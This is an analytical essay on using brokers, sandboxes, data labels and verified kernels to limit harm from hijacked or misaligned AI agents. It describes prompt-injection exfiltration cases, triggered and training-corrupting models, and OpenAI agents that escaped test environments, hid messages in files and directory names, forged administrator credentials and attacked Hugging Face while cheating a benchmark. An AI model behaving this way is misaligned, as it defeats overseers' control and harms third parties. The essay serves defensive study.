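Someone could fairly object that this is all security, not alignment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that by an aligned AI he means one that is "trying to do what you want it to do". A broker doesn't change what a model is trying to do. If the invoice assistant has a goal other than the company's good, it will still have that goal under a payment limit. Despite their paper's title, David and colleagues state that their framework doesn't solve agent alignment.

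The best reply is that limits give people time to correct a misaligned model. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, quotes a simple version of this argument by the writer Kevin Kelly. He says that people correct one another's mistakes all the time and will likewise modify AIs whose decisions they dislike. This works only if the mistakes are small enough to survive. Christiano gives a more precise version in *low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small set of decisions matters much, so that developers can notice bad behaviour and retrain the model before anything irreversible happens.

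In his formal version, ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions the model makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and T is the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with using an aligned model throughout, to roughly

ρ × k × √T

multiplied by some constant. The product ρk is the damage the model can do before retraining. Suppose one bad payment can cost the invoice company at most 2,000 euros, and the assistant makes 20 payments before anyone corrects it. Then ρk is 40,000 euros. The payment limit keeps ρ small, and frequent checks keep k small.

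The bound on the total loss grows with the square root of T, so the bound on the average loss per decision falls as T grows. With 100 times as many decisions, the bound on the total is 10 times higher, and the bound on the average is a tenth of what it was. Mathematicians can prove this for simple learning problems with convex (bowl-shaped) loss functions, but not for neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them and offers informal reasons.

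Under this argument, developers don't have to get the model's aims right on the first attempt or foresee every situation it will meet. If the assistant starts to favour one supplier in circumstances that never came up in training, the developer can train on those cases once they occur. Security contributes to alignment by limiting the harm from real mistakes while the developer learns from them.

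This protection fails if a single permitted action can do too much harm. For example, a company can't make a published salary list secret again, although it can recover money from an honest supplier. For actions like publishing the list, ρ is large however quickly the developer retrains the model, so the broker has to refuse them or leave them to a person.

It also fails if nobody recognises the harm. Christiano warns that a situation can get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. Each order that moves business to the favoured supplier might be one of those pieces. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares a model that went wrong in training to a loyal-seeming employee who has absorbed a slightly wrong version of the company's goals. A long enough record can reveal a gradual drift in the model's behaviour, but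 if the model waits for a particular trigger, there is nothing unusual to find until the trigger occurs. The company then can't correct the model before the first harmful episode, and only the broker limits the harm.

The survey adds that no test before deployment can detect such a model. This claim is true by definition, because it refers to a model that behaves correctly during every evaluation, so it isn't evidence that such models are common.

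Even when people notice a problem, retraining may not fix it. Christiano's argument assumes that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process. If the developer judges the invoice assistant by its own monthly summaries, a false summary can lead the developer to train on a bad decision as an example of good work. If the developer trains only on failures that people catch, training may reward a model for hiding its failures as much as for avoiding them. Bank statements and suppliers' complaints are safer evidence because the assistant doesn't write them.

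Many companies may use the same model, which causes a further problem. At 40 invoices a month, the invoice company would need almost 21 years to provide 10,000 decisions to learn from. A developer with 10,000 such customers could collect that many in a day, but all the copies would share the same fault. If each copy makes 20 bad payments of 2,000 euros before the developer corrects the model, each company loses 40,000 euros and together they lose 400 million. The companies' separate limits don't restrict that total. To reduce it, the developer would have to release a new model to a few customers first, or find faults much sooner.

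Limits also protect people only from the systems that have them, and Peterson and colleagues expect somebody to release an unrestricted AI eventually. *Superintelligence 13* suggests in reply that a restricted AI might be almost as useful as an aligned one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. The objection matters little for the invoice company, since another firm's unrestricted assistant can't log in to its bank. It matters much more for a model that can attack other people's computers, because its victims may never have chosen to use it and have no say in its limits.

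## What does it cost in usefulness, and will people pay it?

The invoice company's limits also block or delay legitimate work. A payment cap holds up a large but genuine bill, and a program that ignores bank details in emails also ignores a supplier's real change of bank. The company can avoid some of these problems by writing better rules, but not all of them, because some tasks require the agent to act on text that an attacker could have written.

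### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

When a user asks an agent to "send this file to my manager", every action is known in advance. The agent fetches the file and sends it, whatever the file contains. But if the user asks it to "do whatever today's to-do list says", only the first step, reading the list, is known. The remaining actions depend on the list's contents, which might include paying Novak or booking a meeting room.

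Costa and colleagues, who designed Microsoft's FIDES, give this difference an exact definition. A task consists of the user's request, the tools the agent may use, and a set D of all the states the data might be in when the agent starts. For each state d, let S(d) be the set of action sequences that would complete the task. Queries to the model don't count as actions. A task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state, so that the sets S(d) have a member in common:

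⋂ S(d), taken over every d in D, is not empty

Otherwise the task is data-dependent. The planner is the part of an agent that picks the next action. With a given model, it realises a task if, for every d in D, the sequence it produces belongs to S(d).

These definitions show why the to-do list task is hard. If the list's contents never affect the planner's choice of actions, the planner produces the same sequence for every list. If that sequence always completed the task, it would belong to every S(d) and the task would be data-independent, which it isn't. So any planner that can realise the task must let the list influence its actions, however able the model is.

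This is harmless if only the user can write to the list, because the company can then label it as trusted. But if colleagues can add entries, or another program copies in requests from incoming email, a rule that only trusted data may influence actions blocks the task by design.

FIDES partly solves this problem by having a quarantined model read the list and return only a choice from a fixed set of actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email. The company still has to relax the strict rule and accept that the choice may be wrong, and someone has to foresee every kind of job the list might contain.

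How often this matters depends on the kind of work. Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark and classed 20 as data-dependent: 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and prompt injections rely on the same behavior.

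Protecting confidential data reduces usefulness further. *Flowsh*, from a team mostly at Microsoft, describes a command shell that tracks which files and websites each command reads. The shell holds back changes to files until it has checked them, and checks every network request before sending it. The team ran 17 office-type tasks three times each, using GPT-6.2 Sol with nobody available to approve exceptions. The agent completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that used untrusted but public data. It completed 6 of the 27 runs that combined untrusted data with confidential data.

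Those 27 runs came from nine of the 17 tasks, so the hard combination was also the most common. The researchers wrote the tasks themselves, but security practitioners describe the same pattern. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar writes that people want an agent to read their data, understand outside information and take action. He adds that pilot projects have failed because companies restricted their agents so much that they were no longer useful.

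### Agents that remember

Memory adds a complication, because an agent may store hostile text one day and act on it the next. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives an example that could come from the invoice company. On Monday, a user asks the agent to save the details of an invoice that contains a hidden instruction and an attacker's bank account. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday".

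SPA, their system, handles each request in four stages:

1. A model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan can contain only six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, having an isolated model read some text, showing something to the user, branching and looping.
2. Software traces the trust and secrecy labels through the whole plan. A step inside a branch inherits the label of whatever decides the branch, so untrusted data can't trigger a protected action indirectly.
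3. If any tool call breaks a rule, SPA rejects the entire plan. The model doesn't get a second attempt, since repeated attempts would let it adjust an unsafe plan until one passed.
4. If the plan passes, an ordinary program executes it exactly and stores the results with their labels. When the model plans a later request, it sees a description of each stored result but not the contents.

The planning model therefore never reads the hidden instruction on Tuesday. The account number is still labelled untrusted when it comes back from storage, so a rule requiring trusted data for payments would block the transfer.

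Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. They also split each of the 97 tasks into two to five successive requests, so that later requests relied on earlier results. The table shows how many tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack and how often attacks succeeded.

| | Single request: completed | Single request: attacks succeeded | Several requests: completed | Several requests: attacks succeeded |
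|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan first, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Plan first, with label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Plan first, no label checks, stored contents visible to the planner | – | – | 65.9% | 0.6% |

In the single-request test, the label checks cut the task completion rate by 24 percentage points, or nearly half, and prevented four successful attacks out of 949. (The 0.2% in the other test includes two runs that the benchmark counted as successes even though SPA had rejected the plan.) On these numbers alone, the checks look like a bad tradeoff.

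The benchmark probably understates the benefit of the label checks. Most of its attacks try to make the agent call extra tools, and fixing the plan in advance already defeats them. The label checks exist largely to stop a false account number from passing through a correct plan, which fixing the plan does not prevent. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attacks barely test delayed harm through memory.

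The test may also overstate the loss of usefulness. SPA sets one trust requirement for all of a tool's inputs, so a single untrusted value is enough to block the plan. This happened in about 53% of runs in the single-request test. For example, a payment tool that required trusted data would refuse any amount taken from a supplier's invoice, even after a check against the purchase order. FIDES can set a separate requirement for each input, which Girrens and Wang suggest could recover some of the lost usefulness. FIDES is also substantially less useful on the same benchmark, but the models and designs differ too much for a direct comparison.

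Hiding the contents of memory from the planner reduced usefulness only slightly, since letting it see stored values raised completion by just 3.4 points. With the label checks on, the agent retrieved the right stored result in 89.9% of the cases where an earlier request had saved one. Also hiding the real tools' descriptions from the planner, in case one of them was hostile, worked much worse. The software failed to match the model's imagined tools to real ones about three quarters of the time.

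### The cost in attention

A company can recover many of the blocked tasks by asking a person to approve them, but this uses up that person's attention. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But Anthropic reports that users gave each prompt less attention as they saw more of them, and that this fatigue appeared within weeks of the launch.

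The journalist Timothy B. Lee writes in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, 2025) that he often didn't understand what Claude Code was asking permission to do, or why. He soon gave it blanket permission for many common commands.

When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%. Users no longer have to judge most commands in advance because the sandbox limits the damage those commands can do. A firm boundary can therefore give an agent more autonomy. Anthropic publishes a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended, and it notes that a company can use an agent much more widely if the agent can only read a database, not write to it.

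However, the boundary has to fit the work. The Flowsh team compared their shell with three fixed sandboxes on the office tasks and on 89 programming tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. Each design had to request approval for any action it couldn't guarantee was safe.

| | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
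| Lax sandbox (allows everything) | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

The strict sandbox never interrupts the user, but it is useless for programming because the agent can't write files. Flowsh scores within 8 to 10 points of the lax sandbox while asking for approval far less often. With approvals switched off, Flowsh completed 58.8% of the office tasks and 61.8% of the programming tasks. It also stopped every attack, even though the researchers let the attacker dictate the model's output once the model had read the hostile text.

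These approval figures assume an ideal approver who refuses every action caused by an attack and allows everything else. Real users are less reliable, but fewer prompts should help them. In 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first prompt was for the attack itself, so the user wouldn't yet be used to clicking "yes". *Flowsh* leaves open whether people make better decisions with its prompts.

Protecting against a misaligned model would take more of people's attention. In these tests, Flowsh let confidential data leave freely as long as the agent had read nothing untrusted. A company can remove that exception to catch a model that leaks data on its own, but *Flowsh* warns that people may then have to approve more harmless actions. Kolluri and colleagues say that in their own design, Prudentia, an action that passes a label check can skip approvals meant to stop an attacker, but not those meant to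 catch the model's mistakes.

Some users avoid approval prompts by choosing "always allow". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, and 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders. Every "always allow" widens those boundaries, and the review found no principled mechanism for narrowing them again. None of the products let users label data as trusted or untrusted, although Microsoft and GitHub have since begun to offer labels to developers.

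*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses a coding assistant connected to GitHub to illustrate the problem. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A common type of GitHub token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can open. A narrower token would be safer, but the user may next ask the assistant to fix a bug, which requires write access.

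They propose that an agent start with little access and borrow more for a limited time, paying from a budget that refills gradually. More powerful access costs more. The price also rises as the agent approaches a dangerous combination, which here means untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things, all in one session. If φ is the fraction of that combination the session has already reached, the price is multiplied by

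1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two. The software never allows all three. Because the agent can see the prices, it could choose a cheaper tool or give up access it no longer needs. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested whether models would do this reliably. They cite a 544-scenario study in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

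### Upkeep, breakdowns and blind spots

Someone also has to keep the rules up to date. McKerchar points out that each new service an agent uses means another change to the list of approved destinations, which becomes a burden across many agents. In his safest arrangement, a broker makes every call to a service in a fixed format, so someone has to define each tool before the agent can use it. Models can draft rules, but Wang and colleagues cite a system whose generated rules covered only about 71% of the necessary constraints. Many products instead rely on plain-English instructions that the agent's own model has to interpret and obey, so a successful prompt injection can defeat them.

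Extra components also add ways to fail. The misconfigured connector in Corvic's vault and the virtual machine that made Cowork unusable when it didn't start both failed safely, but the user still couldn't do the work. McKerchar adds that network controls fail in ways that are hard to predict and diagnose. In the Flowsh tests, 21 programming runs failed because the task needed a program, such as a server, to keep running in the background, and Flowsh stops every program when the command that started it ends.

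Depending on the tasks and settings, agents took 17 to 34% longer with Flowsh than with the lax sandbox and used 17 to 55% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. For most companies, the extra time and tokens probably matter less than a blocked task or an hour spent finding out why a connection failed.

Isolation can also hide an agent from security staff. Companies often run endpoint detection software, which monitors each computer for suspicious programs, file changes and connections. That software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which is a problem for companies that must monitor all their computers to meet compliance rules. Anthropic advises developers of similar products to discuss this with customers early. McKerchar recommends installing the usual monitoring wherever agents run, and names containers and short-lived virtual machines as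 common blind spots. He concedes that this doesn't work for agents hosted by another company. Even where monitoring works, it can't show whether the user intended a destructive command.

### Will organisations keep the limits?

All these drawbacks give a company reasons to loosen its controls. Lee quotes a 2024 paper in which the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with several co-authors, warn that competition will add pressure to do so. They write that as AI systems become faster and cheaper than people, companies, governments and militaries might have to "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions" or lose to rivals that do.

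Lee replies that organisations can keep control without checking every step. They already delegate work to people whose interests differ from their own, and they limit the risk by restricting access and reviewing important decisions. He thinks restricting access is easier with agents than with employees. An employee needs access for the many jobs they do in a week, while a company can start a fresh copy of an agent for each task and give it only the access that task requires.

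He models review on software development. Programmers track every change so that they can undo it, run automatic tests, have an experienced colleague read the code, and may release it to 1% of users first. Other high-stakes work also goes from proposal to review to execution. If an AI designs a factory in five minutes, building it still takes months or years, so a month of review adds little to the total time. Review also brings in information the AI never had. For example, a chief executive might see the plans and realise she forgot to mention a requirement. Managers in fields such as finance and medicine also face serious penalties for approving a bad decision, so they have good reason not to hurry.

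Lee's argument is strongest for large, slow decisions and weaker for small, frequent ones. Suppose a clerk at the invoice company spends three minutes checking each payment. Checking 40 invoices a month takes two hours. Checking 4,000 takes 200 hours, which is more than one full-time job, so a competitor that skips the check saves a salary. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors describe this pressure, but their argument is about human verification. It applies much less to limits that software enforces, because a program can cap payments on 4,000 invoices for little more than it costs on 40.

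Lee also assumes that organisations will restrict access, but surveys from 2026 suggest that many don't. The security company Teleport interviewed 205 security and platform leaders (InfoQ, *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise*, 2026), and 70% said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would get (Infosecurity Magazine, *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*). A survey by Cequence Security and the research firm EMA found that only a third of agents had least-privilege access, yet 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary (Alger, *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access*, 2026). In the same research, 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 2026).

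Checks on that access are patchy too. The software company Syskit found that only 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review (Poireault, 2026, *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*). In a survey, 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*). *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while 49% can audit everything their agents do.

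Several of these surveys come from companies that sell security or access-control products and have an interest in alarming results. Teleport's best-known finding is that 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI had incidents, compared with 17% of those with least-privilege controls. This doesn't show that the extra access caused the incidents. Organisations that restrict access may be more careful in other ways or use fewer agents, and a company may discover excessive access because of an incident. Still, all the surveys found that restricted, well-audited access is far from universal, even though they used different questions and samples.

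It is unclear whether competition is to blame for excess access, which was common before agents arrived. Parkinson and colleagues cite one analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Many companies may never have had the checks that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors expect them to drop. This is also a problem for Lee, because he relies on organisations to supervise agents as they already supervise people and software.

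One result gives Lee's view some support. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. The site asked organisations with autonomous agents whether they let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. In July, 75% said yes, and in August, 56%. The fall may partly reflect who answered, and 56% is still a majority. But one would not expect a fall if competition were steadily forcing companies to remove human review.

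Anthropic's own conduct partly supports each side. It writes that as agents take on work that once needed a person or a team, the loss from not using them tips the balance heavily towards adoption. When step-by-step approvals proved tiresome, Anthropic replaced most of them with a sandbox and later let a classifier make many of the remaining decisions. Human checks, which took more effort, largely gave way, much as Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors feared, while the sandbox stayed. But users have to keep the sandbox switched on, and McKerchar found that most agent products, including Claude Code, left it off by default.

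## Where does the protection break, and do stronger models break it more easily?

Limits can fail even when a company keeps them switched on. A broker can limit every model only if all effects pass through it, it sees each effect correctly, and the model can't alter it. In each failure that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026, at least one of these conditions didn't hold, and several of the failures required little skill from the model.

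### Paths around the check

The Claude Code flaws broke the first condition because they let a stranger's project run a command before the user had agreed to trust the folder. The check was to ask the user for that trust, but the program acted on the project's settings before asking. The model played no part in this, so better training wouldn't have helped.

Anthropic now asks whether the user trusts a project before loading its settings. It also advises developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same computer as cautiously as a request from the internet. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended applying complete mediation, the rule that every access must be checked, to start-up as well.

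Sometimes there is no check at all. OpenAI describes an incident at Irregular, a company that tests its models' hacking skills in simulated environments. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the environment connected. In one exercise, the target's invented name happened to match a real internet domain. Even a well-behaved model could have done harm, because its instructions gave it no reason to think it could reach anything real. To catch this mistake, a short program could try to reach an outside address before each exercise and cancel the exercise if it succeeds.

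### The approved address in Cowork

Cowork's original proxy controlled the connections that the agent's code made, and it correctly applied its rule, which allowed traffic to a list of approved addresses. The list had to include api.anthropic.com because Cowork can't work without calling Anthropic's servers.

An outsider reported how an attacker could use that address. A malicious file in the folder that the user has shared with Cowork contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude follows the instructions and uses the key to upload other files from the folder to Anthropic's file storage. The proxy allows the upload because the address is approved, and the files arrive in the attacker's account.

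The virtual machine worked as intended, and no code had to escape from it. The files leaked because the proxy checked whose servers they were going to but not whose account they were going into. The invoice company would make the same mistake if its payment program checked that money was going to Novak's bank but didn't check that it was going into Novak's account.

Anthropic's servers couldn't easily catch the problem either, because requests from Cowork look the same as requests from any other customer. Only the virtual machine can identify which requests belong to its session, so Anthropic's fix, the proxy that checks for the session token, runs inside the machine. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make the servers fetch material from elsewhere.

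This repair limits whose account can be used, but only for one address. For every other approved address where strangers can open accounts and store files, the company has to add a similar rule or remove the address from the list.

### OpenAI's package service

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of the environments in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications. No outsider had directed them, and they were mostly trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the escape to a route OpenAI had deliberately left open.

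Many of the environments had no internet access, but agents could reach Artifactory, a service from which they could install software packages. From May, agents that were supposed to work alone left one another messages by storing files in Artifactory. Artifactory also had its own internet access for downloading packages, and agents got it to send other requests on their behalf. As in Cowork, the restriction limited where agents could connect but didn't prevent these unpermitted uses of a permitted service. In late June, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to become its administrators, which let them alter the broker itself.

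On July 4, the agents used the service so heavily that it went down. OpenAI's security team blocked a known route to administrator access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. On July 8, the day OpenAI gives for the rebuild, agents regained internet access through another function of the same service. They also began leaving messages again, this time in directory names. Five days later, they obtained the key the service uses to sign credentials and forged administrator credentials.

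The July repair fixed specific flaws but left the agents connected to a complicated program that had internet access. One team at OpenAI had noticed an agent's messages and forbidden connections in late May. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise how much the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed.

In October, OpenAI removed the route altogether. Its frontier models will no longer have internet access during training, according to Campbell (2026), *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments with several layers of isolation. When the company's strongest models tried to break this isolation, they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between isolated tasks. Removing a connection is better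 than patching it, but a developer still has to test whether it is gone.

### Did the standard tools hold?

Anthropic concludes that developers should be wary of custom components, because its own proxy failed while established tools such as hypervisors and gVisor held. It attributes the difference to the years of attacks that the established tools have already survived.

The advice is sensible, but the Cowork case supports it less clearly than it seems. An off-the-shelf proxy with the same list of approved addresses would also have allowed the upload, because the fault was in the rule. Anthropic also couldn't have bought a component with a built-in rule for which account a user's files should go to. Someone has to write the part that connects general tools to a particular product, and mistakes are likely there whoever writes it.

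OpenAI's experience also counts against a broad reading of Anthropic's conclusion. Agents got past the controls of Artifactory, another company's product, several times in two months. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also exploited a recently disclosed flaw in a Linux machine beneath the test environment and gained full control of it. Linux is among the most widely examined software in the world, but the flaw was still usable on that machine after its disclosure. The hardened virtual machines that OpenAI's models later escaped also belong to the class of tools that Anthropic found dependable.

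The tools' different purposes probably explain part of the difference. gVisor is built to contain hostile code, whereas a package service is built mainly to deliver software to programmers. Large numbers of OpenAI's agents also searched for weaknesses for weeks with reduced safeguards, which is a harder test than most products face. A company is still better off using a well-maintained hypervisor than writing its own, provided it installs patches promptly.

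### One broker with many keys

A broker attracts attackers because it stores many agents' credentials together, so one flaw can expose them all. According to Axios, the agents that broke into OpenAI's systems could read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so the breach also reached part of the system meant to detect it.

Suppose the invoice company has three credentials, for its bank, its mailbox and its supplier records, and that an intruder has a 1% chance each year of breaking into any one broker. If a single broker holds all three credentials, the company has a 1% chance of losing them all. If each credential has its own broker and the break-ins are independent, the chance of losing at least one rises to about 3%, but the chance of losing all three falls to one in a million. Splitting the credentials up therefore makes the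 worst case much rarer but doesn't reduce the average loss, which is 0.03 credentials a year either way.

The company gains more protection if two brokers have to agree before any money moves. An intruder then has to break into both, which lowers the chance of success from 1% to 0.01%. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) applies the same idea to a team of agents that pays a small firm's invoices. One agent can only approve payments and another can only make them, so a hijacker who controls only one can't pay anyone.

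All these figures assume that the brokers fail independently. If they run the same software on the same type of machine, one flaw may compromise all of them.

### Misleading the person who approves

When a person decides the unusual cases, that person is part of the broker, and an agent may be able to influence them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured how well AI systems change people's minds in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In their main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

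Elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then coached the debaters for about eight hours with the AI that had beaten them, but the AI still moved opinions 4.1 points more than they did.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the AI was limited to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

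Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI might target people who audit AI systems, but they didn't test this. An opinion about public policy has no correct answer to look up, whereas a clerk who has to approve a new account number for Novak can phone Novak to check it. So the experiments are most relevant to an approver who relies on the assistant's explanation.

The company could have ordinary code fill the approval screen with the supplier's name, the old and new account numbers and the source of the change, and allow the assistant one short line for its reasons. This would keep the assistant from overwhelming the clerk with plausible detail, but some risk would remain. The AI with short replies was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, and the employee in Anthropic's February exercise was fooled by a single routine-looking email. A call to the number already on file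 is a stronger safeguard because the assistant can't control Novak's answer.

### What greater ability changes

Some of these failures hardly depend on a model's ability. A weak model can use an internet connection that someone left open by mistake, and the Cowork upload used a normal function of a normal service. Ability matters more when a model has to find a flaw that nobody has noticed, or use one that is hard to exploit.

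ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on, measures this skill. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent has to turn a real, reported vulnerability into a working attack. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes the results from May. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 at 120 and GPT-5.4 at 54. Every other combination of model and agent software succeeded at fewer than 15.

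By July, OpenAI's models had together answered 700 of the tasks correctly at least once, though this count includes any success over many attempts, so it isn't comparable with the May scores. The remaining 198 tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed in their messages during the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and that some tried riskier routes as they put in more effort. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but still returned to the goal of finding a solution. The shared messages let other agents build on each discovery, so the isolation had to withstand a group of agents with a great deal of computing power. Claude models have also left a sandbox to finish a task.

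Peterson and colleagues foresaw this type of attack. They warned of software that would find new flaws in a system while connected to it, rather than relying on known ones, and they expected such software to appear before AGI. They doubted that today's common computer systems would survive it.

Stronger models also threaten the cryptography that brokers use to check signatures and tokens. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers and a candidate for a US standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, took about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of computing to find an attack that halves its effective key size. For a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴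 to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. If a payment broker had relied on that version, someone who recovered the key could have forged signed approvals.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its larger keys remain impractical to attack. In the same project, Claude improved an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but only on a weakened version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds, and even that attack is completely impractical. AES is older and more heavily studied than HAWK, and it resisted attack better, as we would expect from Anthropic's argument about standard tools.

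### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can use the same models. The HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew its design a day after Anthropic published the attack (The Hacker News, 2026), before any company had come to depend on the design. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that AI has become good at code-breaking at an ideal time, because the world is now moving to new cryptographic standards. Unless AI solves all the mathematical problems behind these standards, people will have better reasons to trust the ones it doesn't solve.

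Defenders benefit only if they can confirm and repair flaws quickly enough. Claude found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Anthropic says people already struggle to keep up with the software bugs that language models discover. Defenders have to get every repair installed, because an attacker needs only one working flaw. The Linux flaw at OpenAI shows that even a public warning may not be enough.

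### Proving that a broker is correct

A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of flaws, leaving none of those flaws for a stronger model to find. Peterson and colleagues cite seL4 as their best example of an operating-system kernel that seems secure, partly because it has such a proof. The proofs show that seL4's code matches its specification, that a program can change only what its capability tokens allow, and that it can learn only what those tokens let it read. The kernel also withstood a full-scale trial attack that, according to Peterson and colleagues, no other software had withstood.

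The main obstacle to verification has been the amount of work it takes. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate that the original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. The proof files now contain about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. To reduce this work, they trained a small language model to write proofs. Given each theorem, along with the relevant definitions and earlier results, the model proved 51.67% of 660 important seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was GPT-4's 27.06% on a different set of 340 theorems.

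Nobody has to trust the model that writes such a proof, because a proof checker rejects any faulty step. Automatic checking also avoids the slow human review that the AES attack needed. The score may somewhat overstate the model's ability. Zhang and colleagues kept the test theorems out of their own training data, but seL4's proofs have been public for years, so the model they started from may have seen them. People had already decided what to prove, which is a large part of the job. But this model has only 7 billion parameters, and larger ones will probably do better.

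A payment broker can be much smaller than a kernel. Verifying a 160-line broker like Dantuluri and Sundi's would take one person between four and five months at seL4's original rate of about 435 lines per person-year, though this is a crude estimate. Their broker is written in Python, so the proof would have to assume that Python, the operating system and the cryptographic software work correctly.

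Alhindi tested what a kernel like seL4 can do for agents. Each agent and tool runs in its own compartment, and an agent can call only the functions for which it holds a capability token. On two of AgentDojo's four settings, with the older model GPT-4o mini, 48% of attacks succeeded when the agent held tokens for every function, compared with 7% when it held tokens only for the functions the user's task required.

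A harder test replaced the model with a script that attempted everything the attacker's goal needed. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases when it had tokens for every function. The kernel stopped 181 of those 248 attacks when the script had only the narrow set. A more able attacker could get past these refusals only by finding a flaw in something the proof doesn't cover. The other 67 attacks would take no greater ability, because they used only functions that the task required. In the test with the real model, about half of the successful attacks sent money to the attacker through the function that the agent needed to pay a bill.

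The narrow set was a best case, because Alhindi took it from the benchmark's own solutions. A company that has to grant access before it knows the task would probably allow more. The agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 58% compared with 68%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a test with only 37 tasks could easily miss a real loss of that size.

### What a proof leaves out

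seL4's proofs cover particular versions of the kernel on particular machines. The table shows how an invoice company that ran its broker on seL4 could still come to harm.

| Outside the kernel's proof | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The processor lets one program read another's memory, contrary to what the proof assumes |
| Start-up | The machine starts with an altered kernel |
| Timing | A program infers a secret from how long another program takes |
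| Configuration | The company uses a version or setting that nobody has verified |
| Surrounding software | The tool that holds the bank login has a bug |
| Policy | The rules allow payments to any account |

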